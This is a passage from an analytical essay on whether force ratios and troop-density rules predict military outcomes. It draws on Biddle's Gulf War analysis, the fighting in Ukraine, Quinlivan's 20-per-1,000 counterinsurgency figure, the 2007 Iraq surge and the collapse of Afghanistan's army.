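Many analysts credited American technology. Coalition aircraft controlled the sky, and the newest American tank, the M1A1, had thermal sights that worked in darkness and blowing sand. But about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing. Biddle estimates that at least 600 of them belonged to units that fought back, more than the whole German army had in Normandy in July 1944. The US Marines, whose opponents included Iraqi armoured divisions, mostly used 1960s tanks without thermal sights, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did.

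Biddle also points to the Army's training centre in the Californian desert, where units with M1A1s nearly always lost mock battles to a force simulating older Soviet tanks. This evidence is weaker because the opposing force practises there all year and the visiting units do not.

Iraqi incompetence, the explanation others gave, does not seem enough to account for the Coalition's low losses. The Iraqis did make serious mistakes. The Guard piled sand around its vehicles instead of digging them in, which made each position visible from thousands of metres away and did not stop a tank round. It laid almost no mines and made little use of artillery, and its forward observation posts gave no warning of the attack. But the British beat poorly performing Italians in 1941, and the Israelis beat poorly performing Arab armies in 1967, and both victors suffered loss rates at least ten times the Coalition's.

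Biddle argues that technology and mistakes multiplied each other's effects. A thermal sight is useful at long range only if the enemy leaves something visible. A tank stays hidden until the attacker is close if it sits in a deep pit and moves up to fire only when its crew sees a target. Air supremacy also helped indirectly, because weeks of bombing had taught Iraqi crews to leave their tanks and shelter when they heard explosions. Many tanks were therefore empty when an attack came without warning, and a timely radio message would have put the crews back in them.

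He tested the argument with a computer simulation of 73 Easting, changing a few conditions at a time while keeping the number of vehicles on each side the same.

| Iraqi mistakes | American advantages | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Poor positions and no warning (as in 1991) | Thermal sights and air supremacy | 2 |
| Poor positions only | Thermal sights and air supremacy | about 2 |
| No warning only | Thermal sights and air supremacy | 5 |
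| Neither | Thermal sights and air supremacy | almost 50 |
| Poor positions and no warning | Air supremacy only | 16 |
| Poor positions only | Air supremacy only | 39 |
| Poor positions and no warning | Neither | 40 |
| Poor positions and no warning | Both, but attackers arrive strung out | more than 25 |

With both mistakes corrected, American losses rose from 3% of the force to more than 70%, and Iraqi losses fell from 86 vehicles to about 30. Lanchester's square law, fitted to these two runs, implies that correcting the mistakes made each Iraqi vehicle roughly 30 times as effective relative to an American one. The Americans would have needed more than five times as many vehicles to make up the difference. No plausible error in counting the two forces would have as large an effect.

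The simulation supports Biddle's claim that the mistakes were necessary for such a one-sided result. It gives less support to his claim that new technology changes little between equally skilled armies, because he describes no run in which attackers without the technology face an error-free defence. Without that comparison, the technology might have saved a skilled attacker from still heavier losses.

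### Biddle's theory of force employment

Biddle developed the argument into a general theory in *Military Power* (2004). Since the First World War, firepower has been able to destroy almost any force caught in the open, so an army's results depend on how well it avoids exposure. Attackers do this by using cover, spreading out and moving in small groups while others fire to keep the defenders' heads down. They also combine infantry, tanks and artillery so that each protects the others from the weapons they are most vulnerable to.

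Defenders use the same methods and add depth. They hold the front line thinly, place further positions behind it and keep reserves for counterattacks. An attacker who gets through the first line is tired, disorganised and further from his artillery, while the defender has had time to see where the main attack is and move troops there.

In this theory, numbers matter most when both armies fight this way. Extra troops then let an attacker keep going longer or a defender build more depth. If an army fights in the open, extra troops mainly give the enemy more targets. The theory therefore predicts that force ratios work best as a guide when the two sides are about equally skilled, which is also Mearsheimer's condition for using the 3:1 rule.

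Besides the Gulf War, Biddle examined two battles whose results he thought were the opposite of what one would predict from numbers and technology. In March 1918 the Germans broke through a British front in France, although trenches, machine guns and artillery supposedly made this impossible. In Operation Goodwood, in Normandy in July 1944, the British attacked with far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans had, but failed against a deep German defence.

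### Kyiv, February and March 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 with a plan to win in ten days. Its main thrust ran from Gomel, in Belarus, south to Kyiv. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the Russians had a 12:1 advantage there. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published the study. Two of its four authors had taken part in Ukraine's wartime decisions, and the four ask readers to treat it as testimony rather than scholarship. Much of their data is secret, so outsiders cannot check what the 12:1 ratio counts.

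The ratio was so high because Russian deception worked. Ukraine expected the main attack in Donbas in the east and kept about half its manoeuvre forces there. Around Kyiv it had one manoeuvre brigade and two artillery brigades. In the first week it formed more battalions there from reservists, military cadets and their teachers, but even counting these, the Russians had a 12:1 advantage. Ukrainian analysts had seen the Russian force north of the capital but concluded that it was a diversion because they judged it too small to surround and capture the city. Although the force was very large compared with the troops in its path, it was small for the task of taking a city of nearly three million people, and a ratio of attackers to defenders does not take the city's size into account.

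The Russians had stalled by the third day and withdrew about a month later. The secrecy that surprised Ukraine had also left most Russian units without orders until 24 hours before the invasion. They lacked ammunition, fuel, maps and working communications. They drove in columns as if on a road march, with instructions to bypass resistance, and many soldiers entered towns with unloaded weapons. Only the front of a column can fight on a forest road, so a 12:1 advantage along the whole axis could shrink to about 1:1 at the point of contact.

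Ukrainian artillery then had a dense target. Across the country, Russia had just over twice as many guns and rocket launchers as Ukraine, but Ukraine matched its artillery fire for the first six weeks. Zabrodskyi and colleagues credit the two artillery brigades, more than the famous anti-tank missiles, with stopping the advance. Ukrainian forces also raised the small Irpin river by half a metre or more, making it a serious obstacle.

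Other analysts give similar explanations. *Russia's Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), blames poor planning, logistics and combat readiness. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) attributes much of Russia's performance in 2022 to the political assumptions behind the invasion. At Mariupol, the same army expected hard resistance and prepared for it. It lost heavily but surrounded the city and destroyed the defence, which suggests that preparation made much of the difference.

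Russia failed at Kyiv despite greatly outnumbering the Ukrainians there, but numbers still mattered in the wider war. *Preliminary Lessons from Ukraine’s Offensive Operations, 2022–23* (Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds, 2024), another RUSI study, concludes that Russia's main problem in 2022 was having too few ground troops to fight on several separate axes. By September its line near Kharkiv was so thin that a Ukrainian attack broke through and advanced almost to the Luhansk region.

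### The Ukrainian offensive of 2023

In June 2023 Ukraine attacked south from Orikhiv towards Tokmak and Melitopol, hoping to cut the land route between Russia and Crimea. Watling and colleagues, working with the Ukrainian General Staff, describe a plan for 12 brigades. Three would pin down Russian forces in the east, three would breach the southern defences on a front of 30 km, three would pass through them to defeat the troops defending Tokmak, and the last three would exploit the breakthrough. The nine southern brigades would face six Russian regiments, a planned advantage of 1.5:1 if each brigade and regiment counts as one unit.

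Ukraine's plan depended on isolating Tokmak within seven days. At that speed, the attackers would have met only 30% of the 105,000 troops Russia had available on the axis. If they had advanced slowly, they would have met all of them, and a 3:1 advantage over the first 30% would have fallen to 0.9:1. Across the theatre, Ukraine had about 400,000 combat troops, including territorial units and border guards, against some 420,000 Russians, so it had no overall surplus to draw on.

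The attack slowed at once. In one sector the assault began about three hours after the artillery preparation, in daylight. Vehicles entered narrow lanes through the minefields, the first one hit a mine or was struck by a missile, and those behind could not pass it or turn around. Russian artillery then fired on the stalled vehicles. Russian troops had also made their minefields up to 500 metres deep, instead of the 120 their doctrine required, according to RUSI's *Stormbreak*. The Washington Post's *In Ukraine, a war of incremental gains as counteroffensive stalls* reports that one brigade was supposed to advance nearly nine miles and reach the village of Robotyne in the first 24 hours. Ukraine took the village almost three months later.

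The explanations differ mainly on what could have prevented the failure. Watling and colleagues think a breakthrough to Tokmak was possible with the forces and speed of the original plan. They blame late equipment deliveries, only a couple of months of training, public discussion that revealed where the attack would come, and the hope that Russian troops would panic. Ukraine's shortage of experienced soldiers had arisen partly at Bakhmut that winter, where its forces inflicted roughly four casualties for each one they suffered. Most of the Russian dead were convicts with little training, while Ukraine was losing men who could have led the new brigades. The exchange ratio counted every soldier equally, so it made the battle look better for Ukraine than it was.

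Kofman and Lee (2023), in *Perseverance and Adaptation*, put more weight on the scale at which the Ukrainian army could operate. A brigade usually attacked with two or three companies, because staffs could not coordinate more and few soldiers had trained for assaults. Western officials complained that Ukraine would not mass its forces. Kofman and Lee reply that larger attacks by inexperienced brigades would probably have caused more confusion and heavier losses. If they are right, Ukraine could have doubled the number of troops behind the front without doubling the number able to attack at once.

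Biddle, in *How Russia Stopped Ukraine's Momentum*, attributes the failure to Russia's deep, prepared defences. He argues that breakthroughs have long required a defender whose positions are shallow or badly prepared, or whose troops will not fight. Russian forces met that description around Kyiv, Kharkiv and Kherson in 2022 but no longer did in 2023. Kharkiv is good evidence for this, since Ukraine broke through there less than a year earlier with fewer Western weapons. But the comparison does not separate the effect of depth from that of numbers, because Russia more than doubled its force in Ukraine between autumn 2022 and June 2023, from about 200,000 to 420,000, and needed those troops to man the deeper positions.

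In *Bound to Lose*, Mearsheimer quotes President Volodymyr Zelensky's admission that Ukraine had lacked munitions and properly trained brigades in the spring. Ukraine was severely short of artillery. It never had more than 55 of its 155-mm guns firing on the main axis at once, while Russia had over 720 artillery systems available to defend it. A planner who compared only brigades with regiments would have missed this disparity in artillery.

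Outnumbered troops could still win small fights. Watling and colleagues report that 15 Ukrainians drove 88 Russians out of a position, at a force ratio of about 0.17:1. By then the Russians had endured two months of heavy fighting. But Ukraine's advance was slow enough for Russia to bring in fresh units and rebuild its defences, so local successes like this never produced a breakthrough.

### Drones and the difficulty of massing troops

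By 2025, massing troops near the front in Ukraine had become much more dangerous. Small drones watch the approaches for kilometres behind the line, and others carrying explosives can strike what they find. The U.S. Army's *Historical Armor Losses* attributes 60–80% of combat casualties in 2025 to drones, and concludes that neither side could concentrate enough forces near the front for effective attacks by a battalion or more. Rob Lee and Shashank Joshi discuss a figure of 80% in ChinaTalk's *Ukraine's Drone War*.

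The overall force ratio is a poor guide to this fighting. In July 2023, the Ukrainian General Staff's figures implied about 1.1 Russians for each Ukrainian combat soldier, but an attacker who had to advance in small groups could not turn such a total into a large local advantage. He would be attacking in waves, which wastes superior numbers under the square law. Drones also let a defender concentrate fire without moving troops. An operator well behind the front can join any fight within range in minutes. If defenders can respond this fast, Davis's theatre ratios are too low, because they assume that help from other sectors comes too late.

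Attacks can still work. Russian forces were still advancing at the start of 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine is leading a military revolution but needs more Western support*. That January, Ukraine's defence minister said about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave. Drones can make up for some missing infantry, but soldiers still have to occupy the positions, and a defender with too few of them leaves gaps.

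Analysts disagree over whether the war in Ukraine is a new kind of war. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the changes there together amount to a revolution in military affairs, meaning a structural shift in how wars are fought. CSIS's *Seizing the Initiative in Ukraine* had earlier inferred from the slow advance of 2023 that the defence held significant advantages. Biddle (2023), in *Why new tech hasn’t revolutionized warfare in Ukraine*, saw only gradual change, of a kind armies have always had to adapt to. His theory fits the early evidence well, since drones and precision weapons were present both when Ukraine broke through at Kharkiv and when it failed at Orikhiv. But he wrote before drones caused most of the casualties, and the fighting of 2025 and 2026 is a harder test of his theory.

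The casualty share alone doesn't show whether drones have strengthened the defence. If drones kill soldiers whom artillery would otherwise have killed, their share can rise to 80% without attackers losing more soldiers than before. The National Interest's *Drones Have Not Yet Killed Armored Warfare* similarly argues that a weapon's ability to destroy tanks does not by itself give the defence the advantage. Better evidence would be a rise in attackers' losses relative to defenders' losses, in attacks of similar size against similarly prepared positions. This comparison would be difficult because commanders have responded to drones by making attacks smaller.

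Countermeasures could also reduce the effect. Excalibur, a guided artillery shell, hit its target about 70% of the time early in the war, but Russian jamming had cut this to 6% by August 2023, according to Watling and colleagues. In a November 2025 memo for the Hudson Institute, Fried calls drone swarms a tactical revolution but doubts that aerial drones will stay dominant as defences against them improve. In *Why Mechanized Warfare Will Still Be Decisive in the Next Land War*, Rutter and Paul (2026) note that the technologies that usually stop armoured attacks have occasionally created openings for them.

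Attackers are also starting to use machines in place of soldiers. The Hoover Institution reports that by mid-2026 Ukrainian ground robots were carrying out thousands of missions a month, and that units increasingly used armed ones to take ground as well as defend it. A typical robot costs about $24,000, so a brigade can buy 77 for the price of one infantry fighting vehicle. A commander who can replace dozens of lost robots may attack at odds he would refuse if he had to send soldiers. He would also have to decide whether each robot counts as a soldier, a vehicle or a round of ammunition before he could calculate a force ratio.

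## Troops per 1,000 people: evidence from individual counterinsurgencies

The figure of 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants comes mainly from an article by James Quinlivan, a RAND analyst, and from two British campaigns he described in it. He did not write that a government needs 20 per 1,000 to win.

### How Quinlivan arrived at his figures

Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, asked how many troops it would take to restore order in a failing state. For each past operation, he divided the number of soldiers, paramilitaries and police by the population, then sorted the results into three bands: one to four per 1,000 people, four to ten, and more than ten. Woodford (2016), in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency*, counts 13 cases in this comparison. The table gives the cases Quinlivan described in most detail.

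| Case | Security forces | Population | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policing in the United States | Sworn officers only | Whole country | 2.3 |
| US Constabulary in occupied Germany | One for every 450 civilians | Most of the American zone | 2.2 |
| UN mission in Cambodia | About 20,000 | 9.1 million | 2.2 |
| Indian campaign in Punjab | 115,000 | 20.2 million | 5.7 |
| US intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 6.6 |
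| Malaya, 1952 | 111,000 | 5.5 million | 20 |
| Northern Ireland | 32,000 | 1.6 million | 20 |

These are the forces that governments used, which may be more or less than they needed. Quinlivan called the cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and noted that they did not always end in success. He did not compare similar wars fought at different densities, so his figures cannot show whether Britain would have failed in Malaya with 10 per 1,000.

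Malaya and Northern Ireland are the only two counterinsurgencies he describes in the top band, and both had about 20 security personnel per 1,000 people. In Malaya, where Britain fought a communist insurgency from 1948 to 1960, the figure depends heavily on who counts as security forces. The nearly 40,000 regular soldiers alone come to about 7 per 1,000. Adding 29,800 regular police raises the figure to 13, and adding 41,300 special constables raises it to 20. Including the Home Guard of 210,000, not all of whom were armed or active at any one time, raises it to 58.

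The forces in Northern Ireland are easier to count, but the example is less encouraging. Britain kept about 32,000 soldiers and police there for more than 25 years, and when Quinlivan wrote, it had only recently begun to reduce its military forces as part of a peace process. At best, 20 per 1,000 was enough to contain the violence over that period, but not to end it quickly.

In both cases Quinlivan divided by the whole population. FM 3-24, the American counterinsurgency manual of 2006, applies its figure only to the area of operations, which makes it less demanding than the British precedents. If three-quarters of the forces in Malaya had worked in districts with half of the people, the density there would have been 30 per 1,000. A planner who sent 20 per 1,000 to similar districts would then have a third fewer troops than the British did.

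### Why the size of the population should matter

Soldiers with experience of Malaya had already rejected the idea that the number of insurgents determines how many troops a government needs. Quinlivan quotes Richard Clutterbuck, who wrote in 1966 that the usual ratios of 10 or 12 soldiers per guerrilla were nonsense and "a dangerous illusion". Woodford reports that Robert Thompson, a British staff officer in the same campaign, later said a journalist had made up such ratios.

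The case for counting inhabitants starts from the fact that insurgents live among them and depend on them for food, money, recruits and silence. Many inhabitants know who the insurgents are, but someone who tells a patrol may be killed before the patrol returns. People will talk only if they expect protection to last. The government therefore has to keep forces in every village and neighbourhood it wants information from, whether or not insurgents are nearby. Once people talk, a much smaller mobile force can find insurgents it could not find otherwise.

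The static force grows with the population because each post can protect only a limited number of people. A permanent post of ten troops for every 500 inhabitants is 20 per 1,000, and if the ten work in three shifts, only three or four are on duty at a time. Quinlivan expected these static forces to outnumber the troops who go looking for insurgents. The Washington Examiner's *Force Size and Stability Operations* (2006) quotes him describing the aim as "not to destroy an enemy but to provide security for residents".

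This reasoning is a good argument for making the force proportional to the population, but it does not establish what the proportion should be. Posts of five would halve the requirement, but whether five are enough depends on how many insurgents might attack them at once, so the required force still depends partly on the number of insurgents. Quinlivan also treated sufficient troop numbers as necessary but not enough for success, since troops only help if a government has a workable political strategy.

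### What 20 per 1,000 means for 25 million people

In the summer of 2003, Quinlivan calculated that Iraq, with 25 million people, would need 500,000 soldiers and police to reach 20 per 1,000 (quoted in OxBlog's *Three Not So Easy Pieces*, 2003). That was more than three times the number of foreign troops in the country.

Keeping such a force in place takes far more people than the force itself, because units must go home to rest and retrain. If f is the fraction of an army that is deployed at any time, then:

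time at home = length of tour × (1/f − 1)

Soldiers on six-month tours get 24 months at home between tours if a fifth of the army is deployed, but only 12 if a third is. At the more sustainable rate of one fifth, keeping 500,000 troops in Iraq would have required a pool of 2.5 million, which Quinlivan called clearly not feasible.

The American Interest's *The Numbers Racket* (2006) started with the number of troops available and calculated the ratio they could provide. The US Army had about 170,000 active soldiers in combat units, who were supposed to deploy one year in three, and another 170,000 in the National Guard, who were supposed to deploy one year in six. At those rates, it could keep about 57,000 active soldiers and 28,000 Guard soldiers abroad indefinitely, or 85,000 in total. In a country of 25 million, that is 3.4 per 1,000 people. Marines, support troops and allies would add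 to this, but most of the 20 per 1,000 would have to come from local forces, so Quinlivan urged the rapid creation of Iraqi forces.

An intervening power that concentrated on the cities first would still need many troops. Quinlivan thought it had to bring the capital under visible control quickly or lose its credibility, so it would need them from the outset. Bogotá had about five million inhabitants in the early 1990s, so 20 per 1,000 there would have meant 100,000 troops and police. Many people in such cities lived in squatter settlements that were hard to patrol because they were dense and lacked proper roads. He estimated that even at 10 per 1,000, maintaining a force in a city of one million could take about a quarter of the US Army's regular infantry battalions.

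In 1995 he concluded that many countries are too populous for outsiders to stabilise at all. He used troop density to warn governments about commitments they could not sustain, and a rough figure is good enough for that purpose. A country that would need 500,000 troops at 20 per 1,000 would still need 250,000 at 10.

### How the figure entered the manuals and left them

The number of troops became a political issue before the invasion of Iraq. On 25 February 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, told a Senate committee that the operation would take "something on the order of several hundred thousand soldiers". Two days later Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, said that estimate was far too high. His deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, said he found it hard to imagine that keeping order afterwards would take more troops than the war itself.

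The American Interest attributes the disagreement partly to personal experience. Shinseki had served in the Balkans, where there had been about 20 peacekeepers per 1,000 people, while Wolfowitz had just seen a very small force topple the Taliban in Afghanistan. Earlier American occupations had succeeded at very different ratios, with about 100 troops per 1,000 people in Germany after 1945 and about five per 1,000 in Japan. For Iraq's 26 million people, the German ratio would have required 2.6 million soldiers and the Japanese ratio 130,000.

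Germany also appears in Quinlivan's table, at 2.2 per 1,000. He counted the constabulary set up after policy shifted to a police-type occupation in October 1945, whereas the larger figure includes the armies that had just won the war. An analyst can thus derive a requirement of 100 per 1,000 or of two from the same occupation, depending on the date and which troops are included.

Few people were applying a formula in 2003. Most of the outside experts The American Interest lists expected an occupation force of 75,000 to 200,000, close to what the United States sent, and none of them had worked through the tasks the troops would have to do. When Iraq fell into disorder, Shinseki and Quinlivan seemed to have been right. FM 3-24 adopted the figure in December 2006.

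Woodford traces how the figure soon disappeared from doctrine. In the 2009 joint counterinsurgency manual, JP 3-24, the armed forces still considered troop density useful but left out the number. They removed all such benchmarks when they revised JP 3-24 in 2013 and FM 3-24 in 2014.

The figure of 20 per 1,000 was more widely accepted outside the manuals. Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues (2010), in *Force Sizing for Stability Operations*, a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) for the Pentagon, observed that officials and journalists had adopted it as a rule of thumb and were using it in the debate over reinforcing Afghanistan. The evidence behind it had received little attention. Woodford himself writes that Quinlivan had concluded that success required 20 per 1,000, which goes beyond the 1995 article, where the figure describes what Britain had done in two places.

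In *Boots on the Ground*, Kozelka (2009), a US Army major, tried to supply the missing support by examining Malaya and Iraq. He concluded that the closer a force comes to 20 troops per 1,000 people, the better its chance of reaching a tipping point. But he chose both wars as examples of success, and a comparison without failures cannot show that troop numbers made the difference. Unlike Malaya, Iraq had detailed records of violence from before, during and after a reinforcement.

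### How many troops were in Iraq in 2007

By late 2006 Iraq had both an insurgency against American forces and a sectarian war between Sunni and Shia Muslims. In January 2007 President George W. Bush announced a reinforcement of about 30,000 troops, known as the surge, and a new commander, General David Petraeus. Petraeus moved soldiers out of large bases into small posts, had them patrol on foot, and told them to protect Iraqi civilians instead of leaving this to Iraqi forces. Between May and December, monthly American deaths fell from 126 to 23, and monthly civilian deaths fell from more than 1,700 to about 500.

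Kneece and colleagues calculate that at the peak of the surge, American, allied and Iraqi forces together reached 20 per 1,000 people across the whole country, and more in the area of operations, which seems to confirm the rule. However, Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro write in *Testing the Surge* (2012) that the US military fell well short of its own standard, which implied about 600,000 soldiers for roughly 30 million Iraqis.

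The two studies differ mainly over which forces to count. In *Testing the Surge*, Biddle and his co-authors put the strength before the surge at about 155,000 foreign troops and 323,000 Iraqi soldiers and police. The surge added 30,000 Americans, and Iraqi forces grew by about 37,000 by September 2007. By the end of that year there were also 100,000 Sons of Iraq, local armed groups under contract to the Americans. Population estimates also range from the 25.5 million Kozelka used to the 30 million in *Testing the Surge*.

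| Forces counted | Total | Per 1,000 of 25.5 million | Per 1,000 of 30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign troops, December 2006 | 155,000 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| Foreign troops during the surge | 185,000 | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| Foreign and Iraqi forces, December 2006 | 478,000 | 18.7 | 15.9 |
| Foreign and Iraqi forces, September 2007 | 545,000 | 21.4 | 18.2 |
| The same with the Sons of Iraq, end of 2007 | 645,000 | 25.3 | 21.5 |

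Using the smaller population estimate, the surge took Iraq past 20 per 1,000 just as violence began to fall, but using the larger one, Iraq reached 20 only if the Sons of Iraq are counted. Troops and police increased by only about 14% in total, so an ordinary disagreement over the census can determine whether Iraq crossed the supposed threshold. Biddle and colleagues add that the reinforcement could have been decisive by itself only if the earlier density was just below some critical level, which there is no particular reason to expect.

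The quality of the Iraqi forces is a larger uncertainty. They supplied more than half of the increase and about two-thirds of the total. In September 2007 a commission assessing them for Congress reported that the regular police could not protect neighbourhoods from insurgents and sectarian violence. It judged the National Police "not viable in its current form", partly because of sectarianism in its units. Counting each Iraqi soldier or policeman as half an American would reduce the density from 18.2 to 12.2 per 1,000.

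Kozelka's figures for December 2005 had the same problem. He counted 183,000 foreign troops but only about 54,000 Iraqis, because he included only Iraqis rated as operational. Together they came to a little over nine per 1,000 people. A year later, the count of all Iraqi soldiers and police was six times as high as his. Some of the gap is growth, but much of it is probably because the later count included those not rated as operational.

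### Whether troops or defectors reduced the violence

Much of the Sunni insurgency changed sides around the time of the surge. Sunni tribes and insurgent groups had been allied with al-Qaida in Iraq, the most violent Sunni organisation. In autumn 2006 Sheikh Sattar Albu Risha's tribe in Ramadi, in the western province of Anbar, began helping American forces in exchange for protection. The movement, which became known as the Anbar Awakening, spread across central Iraq over the following year, and most of the secular Sunni insurgency joined the Sons of Iraq.

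Some analysts credited the surge with the fall in violence, and others credited the Awakening. A few thought sectarian killing had fallen because Baghdad's neighbourhoods had separated, leaving fewer potential victims within reach. Biddle and colleagues tested these explanations with military records of 193,264 violent incidents between February 2004 and December 2008, and with interviews of 70 officers who had fought in Iraq. The interviews covered 22 of the 25 districts where 90% of the violence in 2006 took place. Biddle and colleagues rejected the separation explanation because Shia militias that had driven Sunnis from mixed neighbourhoods had gone on to attack neighbourhoods that were mostly Sunni.

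They then asked whether the Awakening could have succeeded without the surge. Sunni groups in Anbar had tried to break with al-Qaida at least four times before. One group, the Anbar People's Council, brought together 17 tribal elders and many former insurgents in late 2005 and sent men to join the police. Al-Qaida bombed a recruitment drive, killing 70 people, and by the end of January 2006 it had killed almost half of the founding elders, and the council disbanded. Biddle and colleagues concluded that defectors needed American forces close enough to protect them, and that the surge provided this where earlier deployments had not.

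To find out whether the surge could have worked without the defectors, Biddle and colleagues looked at 38 areas where the Sons of Iraq formed. Each area was assigned to a particular military unit, and the interviews showed when the Sons of Iraq had started there. The researchers measured each month's violence as a percentage of the area's worst month, then compared the trend over the three months before the start date with the trend over the three months after. If the surge alone was enough, violence should already have been falling fast before the Sons of Iraq appeared.

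On average, violence fell by 2.5 percentage points a month before the Sons of Iraq formed and 5.8 points a month afterwards. The decline was faster afterwards in 24 of the 38 areas. At the earlier pace, violence would have taken 40 months to fall from its peak to zero, and the surge lasted about 17. When the Sons of Iraq formed, violence was still at 97% of its level just before the surge, so the insurgents who changed sides do not seem to have done so because the reinforcements had already beaten them.

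Of the other 14 areas, Biddle and colleagues regard only three as clear evidence that the surge was enough, and they treat the remaining 11 as ambiguous. These include two parts of Diyala province where violence fell steeply before the Sons of Iraq formed, during operations involving about 25,000 American and 50,000 Iraqi troops. Troop density there was more than three times the national average, which puts it above 50 per 1,000 if that average includes Iraqi forces. They also include the area around Haqlaniya, a town of 10,000, where the Army stationed a full company, about twice the average density. Large numbers of troops may well be able to suppress an insurgency without defectors, but the United States could not have provided such numbers across all the contested parts of Iraq.

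Biddle and colleagues concluded that the surge and the Awakening were both necessary and that each made the other more effective. American troops kept the defectors alive, and the defectors identified their former comrades and those comrades' safe houses and roadside bombs. The argument for troop density also relies on protected people providing information, but those people are ordinary residents. In Iraq, the most valuable information came from former insurgents, who knew far more.

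Their statistical comparison has weaknesses. Violence eventually fell in nearly all of these areas, so wherever it was still high when the Sons of Iraq formed, a steep decline was likely whether or not they caused it. The effect appears strongest in those same areas. The trend improved in 14 of the 15 cases where violence was still above half its peak, but this is weaker evidence of an effect than it seems.

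The following year, Hagan, Kaiser and colleagues raised other objections in *Assessing the Synergy Thesis in Iraq*. They thought that a cease-fire mattered more than the Sons of Iraq. Muqtada al-Sadr, who led the largest Shia militia, announced the cease-fire on 29 August 2007. Civilian deaths across Iraq then fell from 2,390 in August to 1,287 in September. The share of Iraqis who said that security in the country had worsened over the previous six months fell from 61% in a national survey just before the cease-fire to 26% six months later. Hagan and colleagues also argued that in eight of the 24 supporting areas, violence was already falling before the Sons of Iraq formed and did not fall sharply afterwards.

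The August death toll is a poor baseline because it includes the bombing of Yazidi villages in northern Iraq, which killed several hundred people in a day. The timing in individual areas is also evidence against the cease-fire as the main explanation. In 13 of the 38 areas, the Sons of Iraq had formed by the end of May, so the next three months had almost entirely passed before the cease-fire began. *Testing the Surge* reports that the trend improved in 11 of those 13 areas, or nine without the two that Hagan and colleagues dispute. The cease-fire probably does explain some of the later decline, especially in Shia parts of Baghdad, which the 38 areas largely leave out. Biddle and colleagues see the cease-fire as partly a result of the Awakening, because once Sunni attacks diminished, Shia militias lost support and American troops were free to turn on them.

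In the same exchange, Jon Lindsay and Austin Long, who had both worked in Anbar during the surge, argued instead that the Awakening had not needed extra troops. When one tribe near the Syrian border turned against al-Qaida in 2005, a single Marine battalion was responsible for the area, and al-Qaida never recovered there. By mid-2007 American forces were working with tribal fighters in all of Anbar's main cities, while the few surge troops sent to the province mostly searched remote areas for remnants. Lindsay and Long thought the tribes lacked artillery, aircraft, communications, intelligence and money. They thought the Anbar People's Council had failed because it received no American support, and they doubted it had ever asked for any.

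This is good evidence that the reinforcement was unnecessary in Anbar, but weaker evidence that troop numbers did not matter there. As Lindsay and Long acknowledge, the province already had five times as many conventional American troops per inhabitant as Baghdad before the surge. They also showed that the start dates in the interviews may be unreliable. In Muqdadiyah the military reported a successful "neighbourhood watch" in March 2007, almost a year before the date that Biddle and colleagues give for the Sons of Iraq. If many units had such groups before the groups became known as Sons of Iraq, local allies may have caused part of the fall in violence attributed to troops alone.

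This evidence cannot separate the effect of troop numbers from the effect of Petraeus's methods, because both changed at the same time and the officers whom Biddle and colleagues interviewed reported no departures from the new methods. Biddle and colleagues suspect that the methods may have mattered more, given how small the reinforcement was. Comparing provinces does not settle the question. The Middle East Forum's *Assessing the Surge in Iraq* points out that violent incidents at first increased in eight of the nine provinces that received more American battalions. This could mean that the reinforcements did not help, but troops who move into insurgent territory will get into more fights there even if they are winning.

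Kozelka recounts that critics in Congress such as John Murtha and John Kerry agreed that the original force had been too small, but opposed adding to it because they thought a larger American presence would look like an occupation and feed the insurgency. The density rule doesn't account for this effect because it counts a foreign soldier and a local policeman equally.

The rule also barely accounts for insurgents changing sides, which did most to change the war. For example, a province with a million inhabitants, 20,000 troops and police, and 2,000 insurgents has a troop density of 20 per 1,000 and a tie-down ratio of counterinsurgents to insurgents of 10:1. If 500 insurgents change sides, troop density rises only to 20.5 per 1,000, while the tie-down ratio rises to nearly 14:1. Neither figure includes the information the 500 can give the government about the other 1,500.

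### Afghanistan and the strength of forces on paper

Early in the war in Afghanistan, there was less than one foreign soldier per 1,000 inhabitants, and that seemed to be enough at the time. Kneece and colleagues found that troop density remained much lower than in Iraq up to the time of their study, even counting Afghan forces.

The apparent success of the surge in Iraq encouraged calls for another in Afghanistan. Biddle and colleagues warned in 2012 that unless insurgents changed sides there on a comparable scale, success would be slower and harder to achieve. American commanders were supporting Afghan village militias, partly on the model of the Sons of Iraq. But the Sons of Iraq had included experienced former insurgents who knew the enemy, and large American units were nearby to support them. The Afghan militias consisted mostly of villagers with little training, often far from any major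 conventional force, and no insurgents had changed sides to join them.

Foreign forces handed security over to the Afghan army and police in stages between 2011 and 2014. In 2021 the Afghan government had about 300,000 soldiers and police on its rolls for some 40 million people, or 7.5 per 1,000. That August the Taliban captured most provincial capitals in little more than a week and entered Kabul on the 15th. The last American troops left at the end of the month.

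Many Afghan units surrendered or went home without a serious fight, including in cities they had enough troops to defend. A force that is merely too small should lose its outlying districts first and then hold on where it is concentrated. The government's 7.5 soldiers and police per 1,000 people was well below the density rule's 20, and it would have needed 800,000 in total to meet the rule. But the additional 500,000 would not have helped if they had also given up without a serious fight.

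American auditors had warned for years that the rolls included "ghost soldiers", who had deserted, died or never existed, and whose pay went to their commanders. Others were real but absent from their posts. Suppose that 80% of the 300,000 existed, that three-quarters of those were at their posts, and that half of those were willing to fight. These invented shares would leave 90,000 effective soldiers and police, or about 2.3 per 1,000 people, which is the density of ordinary policing in the United States.

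An audit can in principle measure corruption and absence. Willingness to fight is harder to measure because it depends on what each soldier expects the others to do. A soldier who believes that the next post is about to surrender has a strong reason to surrender first. The share willing to fight can therefore drop from half to almost none within days, while the number on the rolls stays the same. A similar process worked against the insurgents in Iraq in 2007. Each group that joined the Sons of Iraq could lead American troops to insurgents who were still fighting, which gave the remaining groups more reason to seek their own deal.

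## Troops per 1,000 people: evidence across many counterinsurgencies

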